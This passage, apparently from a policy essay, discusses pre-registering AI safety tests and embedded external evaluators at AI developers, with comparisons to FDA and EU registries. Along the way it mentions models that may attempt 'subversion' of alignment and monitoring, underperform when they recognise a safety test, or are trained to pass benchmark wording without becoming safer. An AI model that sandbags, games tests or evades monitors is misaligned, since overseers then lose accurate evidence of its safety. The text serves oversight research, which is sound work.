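- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access, and can talk freely to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive them.
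- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

None of these conditions explicitly requires the company to provide a list of every test it has run, but the last one should let evaluators look for such a list or compile their own.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, so that evaluators can follow changes, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavorable, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if they weren't resolved.

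The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. These clauses would reduce the developer's legal risk, but they would also bring back selective reporting, because the developer could withdraw whenever the findings looked bad. If a contract has such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer used it.

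OpenAI published its own principles in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases and check whether staff followed the conditions in them. Developers would have time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could request redactions. Allowing time for repairs is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but the eventual report should still describe the original problem and give its date, or readers will learn only about the repaired system.

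### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

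1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

Claims like these could go into a registered plan, because they specify beforehand what would count against the developer. Evaluators need a complete record to check them. A single incident would disprove the third claim, so an evaluator has to search all the logs or a random sample of them. If OpenAI chose the sample, finding nothing would prove very little. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), Apollo adds the claim that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models.

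On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying training, evaluations, internal use, and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

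The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

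If an employee mentions a test that OpenAI never reported, Apollo would have to find the test in records it can use or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The right to report a refusal is valuable here, because readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to answer.

Apollo may not hear about such a test. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

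By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and objected to Apollo's speaking out while talks continued. Nightingale considered the access too limited to assess Apollo's four claims. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

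The talks were continuing, so Apollo may get more access. But OpenAI had promised access only to "selected" models and checkpoints, and that wording allows this kind of dispute. If the developer chooses what the evaluator examines, it can leave out a bad result without removing anything from the evaluator's files. An agreed list of models, training stages and test records, published before the work began, would have let outsiders judge who was right.

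### The other agreements

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and see the relevant checkpoints, monitoring records, and outputs from training and evaluation. This access gives METR something closer to a complete record, but only for that run.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

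The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found an alarming result in a model that OpenAI then shelved, the committee would learn of it but the public might not.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears broader. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. Whether METR can reconstruct a full list of tests depends on whether Anthropic keeps one and lets METR check it against the underlying records.

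### Who would hold a registry and enforce it?

| Arrangement | Who sees every test | Who may publish | Penalty for a missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug file | The FDA, apart from some foreign trials | The company, and the FDA in its reviews of approved drugs | The FDA can withhold approval |
| Master schedule | The laboratory's quality unit, and inspectors on request | Usually the company | The FDA can reject studies or disqualify the laboratory |
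| EU food-safety rule | EFSA, if the company or laboratory notifies it | EFSA, after an application arrives | Invalid application and at least six months' delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No outsider | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on what employees tell it | None, but Apollo can describe its limits publicly |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No outsider | Transluce, for released models only | None, but it can complain to the board's safety committee |
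| METR at Anthropic | Possibly METR, depending on the records | METR | None announced |
| GovAI's recommendations | Evaluators, if the company logs every test | Evaluators, at least quarterly | Escalation to the board and possibly a government body |

In the three older systems, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell its product, so the regulator can require a complete record. An embedded evaluator can only criticize the company or leave. If it leaves, it loses the access it needs to do its work, and the company can replace it with a more agreeable evaluator.

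Voluntary assessments can also put more open companies at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who take part face legal and reputational risks that others avoid. A law requiring all developers to take part would remove that disadvantage.

The developer would have to keep the detailed log, because nobody else can record tests as they happen. An outside body should hold the list of planned tests, so that the developer can't rewrite it. A public repository could store the plans but couldn't make a company file them. An industry body would depend on the companies it oversees. A government regulator is the better choice if it has technical staff and can compel companies to hand over records.

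In Europe, the AI Office already receives developers' frameworks and model reports, so it could hold the plans too. It could copy the food-safety rule by treating a model report as incomplete until the developer explains every mismatch with the list. Six months would be a very long delay for an AI model, and even a few weeks might make a developer keep its records in order.

No US agency has a general power to delay a model's release in this way, but auditors could help detect omitted tests. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. If companies also had to keep a master schedule of tests, an auditor could pick tests from it at random and ask for each result. To find unlisted tests, the auditor could pick runs from the computer logs and check whether each one was on the schedule.

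## Can a developer follow its registered plan and still mislead?

A developer can register a plan, run every test in it, publish every result, and still mislead readers about how safe its model is. The plan may be so vague that no result would count as a failure, or the test may have little to do with the danger. The main remedy is for outsiders to review the plan before testing starts, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some clinical trials. Fixed plans also have drawbacks in a field that changes this fast.

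### Vague and lenient plans

Suppose a developer registers four cyberattack tests and promises to "weigh the results as a whole" before deciding whether the model is dangerous. It can then reach either conclusion, whatever the scores, and still have followed its plan. Careful teams also leave gaps in their plans. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, describes medical researchers in the Netherlands who made some decisions during a registered trial without considering any alternatives, so they could not have registered those decisions because they didn't know they were making them.

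Vagueness is the easiest of these problems to fix. Before testing begins, two people outside the project can invent some scores and separately work out what the plan would require the developer to do. If they disagree, the plan needs another draft. This exercise would probably have revealed the ambiguity in Khurdi's rule about "pooled" rates.

A precise plan can still favor the developer. Maziarz uses the term "pre-hacking" for registering whichever design is most likely to give the desired result. For example, a drug company may make its drug look better by comparing it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Maziarz mainly worries about academics who want novel findings, but a developer that knows its own model well could do the same with a safety test.

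A developer has a lot of freedom in choosing the scoring rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the questions in five popular benchmarks of harmful answers from their scorers. A scorer is the AI judge and the instructions for deciding which answers are unsafe. The study put every set of questions to 13 open-source models and ran the answers through every scorer. The table shows the results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, with the same answers scored in every row.

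| Scorer | Criterion for an unsafe answer | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gives some level of answer to the request | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Gives a specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complies to a large degree with a request that breaks policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

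If a plan had required fewer than 20% of these answers to be unsafe, the models as a group would have passed with JailbreakBench's scorer and failed with any of the others. A developer could defend choosing JailbreakBench's scorer, since an attacker needs specific details. That scorer also gave the most consistent results when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the questions, though low rates leave less room for variation.

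A developer can reduce this problem by registering several scorers and publishing the results from all of them. This adds fairly little work, because the model has to answer each question only once. The plan must also specify which scorer's result counts, or what happens if the scorers disagree. The choice matters most for comparisons between models of middling safety. In the study, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most combinations of questions and scorers, while the rank of one model adapted for finance by its makers varied across nine places.

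### Tests that miss the danger

A precise test with a fair scorer can still measure the wrong thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the usual method as a "proxy of a proxy", because researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. In its survey, 68% of benchmarks send the model a single message and score the reply. A developer could register one of these for an AI agent that works alone for hours, but the result would reveal little about what the agent does hours into a task.

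*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single trait. If a model refuses to help with fraud but readily helps with stalking, its average refusal rate doesn't accurately describe its behavior on either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found some evidence of this problem. If benchmarks measure particular harms, scores for the same harm on two benchmarks should agree more closely than scores for different harms on one benchmark. In their preliminary analysis, this was true for only four of ten kinds of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

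The best reply is to make the developer explain in the plan how its measurements relate to real-world use. Under the framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, evaluators should do this and note where the link is uncertain. A developer can also add more realistic tests, such as the laboratory trial with novices, although that trial was inconclusive. But nobody can register a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a language model that is also trained on genetic data and identifies biological threats that people have missed.

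Weak elicitation can make even a relevant test misleading. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common software flaw. When another team put better software around the same model, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that had registered the original setup and a danger threshold of 50% would have cleared the model without breaking its plan.

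They conclude that tests can never show that a model lacks an ability, because no one can know whether the testers brought out its best performance. This is true of claims about everything anyone could ever get the model to do. But a developer can support a narrower claim about misuse by a particular kind of attacker, provided its testers are better than that attacker. The developer can give its testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. The plan should therefore name the attacker and set the testers' time and tools to match. This approach works much less well against a hostile government, or if someone steals the model and can retrain it at leisure. Attackers' methods also improve, so the developer should give the claim an expiry date.

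Training can raise a score without making the model safer. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests worded like those in a public benchmark, but the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded. The developer could register the benchmark and truthfully report a nearly perfect score. An outside body could expose the problem with secret questions, but only if those questions differed enough from the public ones. The developer should also have to disclose in the plan whether it trained the model on similar material.

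Cotra thinks outside investigators should form their own hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence in many different ways, instead of mainly checking a company's claims. A model is less likely to have learned to pass a test that an investigator has only just invented. She also thinks investigators should publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the conclusions.

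Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The International AI Safety Report cites evidence that some underperform during safety testing, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

### Conclusions that go too far

A developer can report an accurate result and then draw too broad a conclusion from it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, shows how easily this happens by asking readers to name the capital of Laos, then asking again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will pass the second. Similarly, a model that can find errors testers have added to a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

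In the sample plan for the laboratory test, the developer claims that the model is worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but the test contains only written questions. A pass would show only that the model scores below the experts on questions like these, with the specified tools and effort. To support the claim about laboratory work, the developer would also need evidence of how well the questions predict performance in a laboratory.

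Developers also often say that a new model is safer than the last one. Such comparisons need a margin of error, which researchers often leave out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A developer could register the exact sentence it will publish for each possible result, much as the UK's AI Security Institute drafts its headline statements before testing. But companies talk about their models in many places. A developer could publish the registered sentence deep in a long model report and still announce its "safest model yet" on launch day, so the plan should also cover the launch announcement.

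### The objection from weak theory

Some psychologists think pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistics and the underlying theory. Registering a test does not improve a poor theory, and they saw little reason to expect that writing a plan would lead anyone to a better theory. If a researcher's random guess about an experiment happened to come true, they argued, nobody would trust it more because it had been written down first. *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) quotes another psychologist, Greg Francis, who made a similar point by asking whether researchers without a theory would be registering "guesses."

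This objection has some force for AI safety tests. No one has a well-tested theory of how a score on a biology benchmark relates to the chance of an attack, so a developer that registers a threshold of 40% is partly guessing.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who promotes pre-registration, answered an early version of the paper sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* on Bayesian Spectacles. He agreed that registration does not make up for a weak theory, but said its purpose is to stop researchers from biasing their results, often without realizing it. He pointed out that astrophysicists have much stronger theories than psychologists and still use "blinded" analyses, which keep researchers from adjusting their methods to get the answer they want. He also challenged the critics to name one psychological theory that leaves no choice about how to analyze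 the data, and doubted that they could.

BETA, a team in the Australian government that applies behavioral science to policy, similarly argued that even a good theory rarely settles how to treat outliers or missing data, so researchers can still make choices that favor their hypothesis. It suggested that the case for registration may be stronger for evaluations of government programs, which test whether a policy works rather than whether a theory is right. AI safety tests are closer to these evaluations, because a developer has to decide whether to release its model even if the science is immature.

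The SIPS conference talk *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025) added that few people have the skill and time to work out whether a theory is strong. Most readers of a model report don't have both, so they can't easily judge a developer's reasons for choosing an analysis, but they can check whether the developer chose it beforehand.

Wagenmakers is right that pre-registration is meant to protect against bias, and developers need some protection of that kind. But Szollosi and colleagues warned against treating registration as a sign of good research, because people can register bad methods too. A regulator that rewarded companies for the number of plans they filed would make this mistake.

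### Agreeing on the design beforehand

Journals review registered reports before the research begins, and the FDA has done something similar for drug trials since Congress passed a law on the subject in 1997. Under a procedure called Special Protocol Assessment, a company can ask the agency to agree in advance that a trial's design is good enough to support an application for approval. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the steps:

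1. The company normally meets the agency to discuss the trial and the questions it needs to settle.
2. It submits the full protocol, including the planned statistical analysis and its specific questions. Each request covers one protocol, and companies normally can't apply for a trial that has already begun.
3. FDA staff review the critical features, such as who can enter the trial, the dose, the outcomes and the analysis. They don't check every line. They aim to reply within 45 days, or later if they need outside advice.
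4. The agency sends a letter that records what it has agreed to. If it does not agree, the company can revise the protocol or go ahead anyway, since the whole procedure is voluntary.

Once the trial has begun, the agreement binds the FDA unless the company consents in writing to a change, or the head of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the start. For example, new data may cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients, or the agency may learn that the company left important facts out of its request. The agreement also stops binding the FDA if the company substantively changes the protocol without the agency's consent.

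The FDA's drug center made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them. An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the agency still has to judge the results and the rest of the application.

One of the rare withdrawals involved Amarin's agreement for ANCHOR, a trial of whether adding its drug Vascepa to statins lowered patients' triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2011 Amarin announced that the trial had met its main goal. Two years later, the FDA revoked the agreement because it no longer accepted lower triglycerides as sufficient evidence that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in such patients. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading. The company asked the FDA to reinstate the agreement. According to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation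 PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA*, the agency refused and said Amarin's evidence supported testing whether the drug prevented major cardiovascular events, which another trial was already studying.

By Amarin's account, the ANCHOR trial succeeded on the measure the company and the FDA had agreed on. But that measure, triglycerides, was a stand-in for heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA had lost confidence in the stand-in. The same could happen to any benchmark score that stands in for a real danger. Companies want to know when a regulator may change its mind, and BIO (2016), a biotechnology industry group, asked the FDA to explain more clearly what counted as a substantial scientific issue.

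The EU's AI Office or a national testing institute could offer AI developers a similar procedure. The developer and the reviewer would agree on the scorer, the testers' effort, the threshold and the conclusion that each result would support. This would catch many vague or lenient plans. It would also protect developers, since the reviewer could not demand a harder test just because it disliked the score. Either side could reopen the agreement for reasons such as another team publishing a much better way to bring out the ability being tested.

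Developers in a hurry to release a model would resist a 45-day review like the FDA's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes advance review of risky research plans, notes that ethics boards and the FDA are much slower than an automated system could be. Software could quickly check that a plan names its threshold and scoring rule. Judging whether a test captures a new danger would be harder to automate, because experts themselves disagree about that.

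AI reviewers would also have few past cases that link a test score to real harm. The FDA can draw on decades of trials to see which measurements predict patients' health, and it still changed its position on triglycerides. AI reviewers may approve a poor test in good faith, and the developer could then cite the approval as evidence that its model is safe. Finally, drug companies volunteer for FDA review because they will need the agency's approval later, but most AI developers have no such reason to submit their plans for review.

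### The case against fixed plans

A registered plan can go out of date quickly. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, names leaked questions and saturation as common causes. A developer that registers a test in March may know by June that the result will be worthless.

The usual response is to allow dated amendments, since plans are, as Carro and colleagues put it, "not carved in stone". But researchers disagree about how much an amended plan is worth. Maziarz describes a dispute between Daniël Lakens and Mark Rubin. Lakens thinks some departures from a plan make the conclusions more valid, while Rubin thinks registration doesn't help readers judge how demanding a test was if researchers can depart from the plan at all.

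Rubin's rule would be too strict for safety testing, because ignoring a better prompt found halfway through would make the test less demanding. Still, once staff have seen some results, an amendment is only as trustworthy as the reasons for it. If a developer amends half its plan, readers have to judge each choice on its merits, much as they would without a plan.

Red-teaming is especially hard to plan because testers make progress by noticing something odd and pursuing it. Defenders of pre-registration propose letting testers explore freely and labeling the results as exploratory, as the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* requires.

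Labeling unplanned tests "exploratory" works better for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If red-teamers try whatever occurs to them for a week and find nothing, readers can't easily tell how much that means, so the label is a fair warning. But if they get the model to write working malware, they have proved that it can, whether or not anyone planned the attempt. A developer could use the label to make that finding sound tentative. To prevent this, the plan could require the developer to treat any serious exploratory failure as real and to run a planned test of how often it happens before releasing the model.

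Thresholds can also turn out to be badly chosen. A developer that promised to keep unsafe answers below 20% and registered the ForbiddenQuestions scorer would probably find that almost any model failed, including fairly harmless ones. It would then have to apply costly, unnecessary safeguards or break its promise. The developer could amend the threshold and report the result under both versions, but readers still might not be able to tell whether the old threshold was a mistake. This would be especially hard to judge if the change came shortly before a release, as some changes to companies' safety frameworks have.

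The last objection is that plans take time. Lakens (2025) cites a survey with 288 responses in which about 62% of researchers had pre-registered a study and the main barrier was time. A later survey by Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, is subtitled "better science but more work". Advocates acknowledge in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (2019) that making decisions before an analysis takes practice. The FDA estimates that a company spends about 15 hours on average preparing a request for a Special Protocol Assessment. That is little compared with the work of running a drug trial, but it would be a large addition to an AI test that finishes in minutes.

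Short standard plans would help. The FDA doesn't ask for special review of routine drug shelf-life studies, because its guidance already describes how to do them. AI developers could likewise reuse a standing plan for each routine test. Carro and colleagues also suggest a quick first pass through the planning stages to get feedback before the full evaluation.

However, a standard test is the easiest kind to train for, since the developer knows months ahead what it will contain. A regulator would have to replace the questions regularly and sometimes the whole test. Standard plans also don't cover new dangers. For those, the developer would have to design a test from scratch and allow time for someone to review it.
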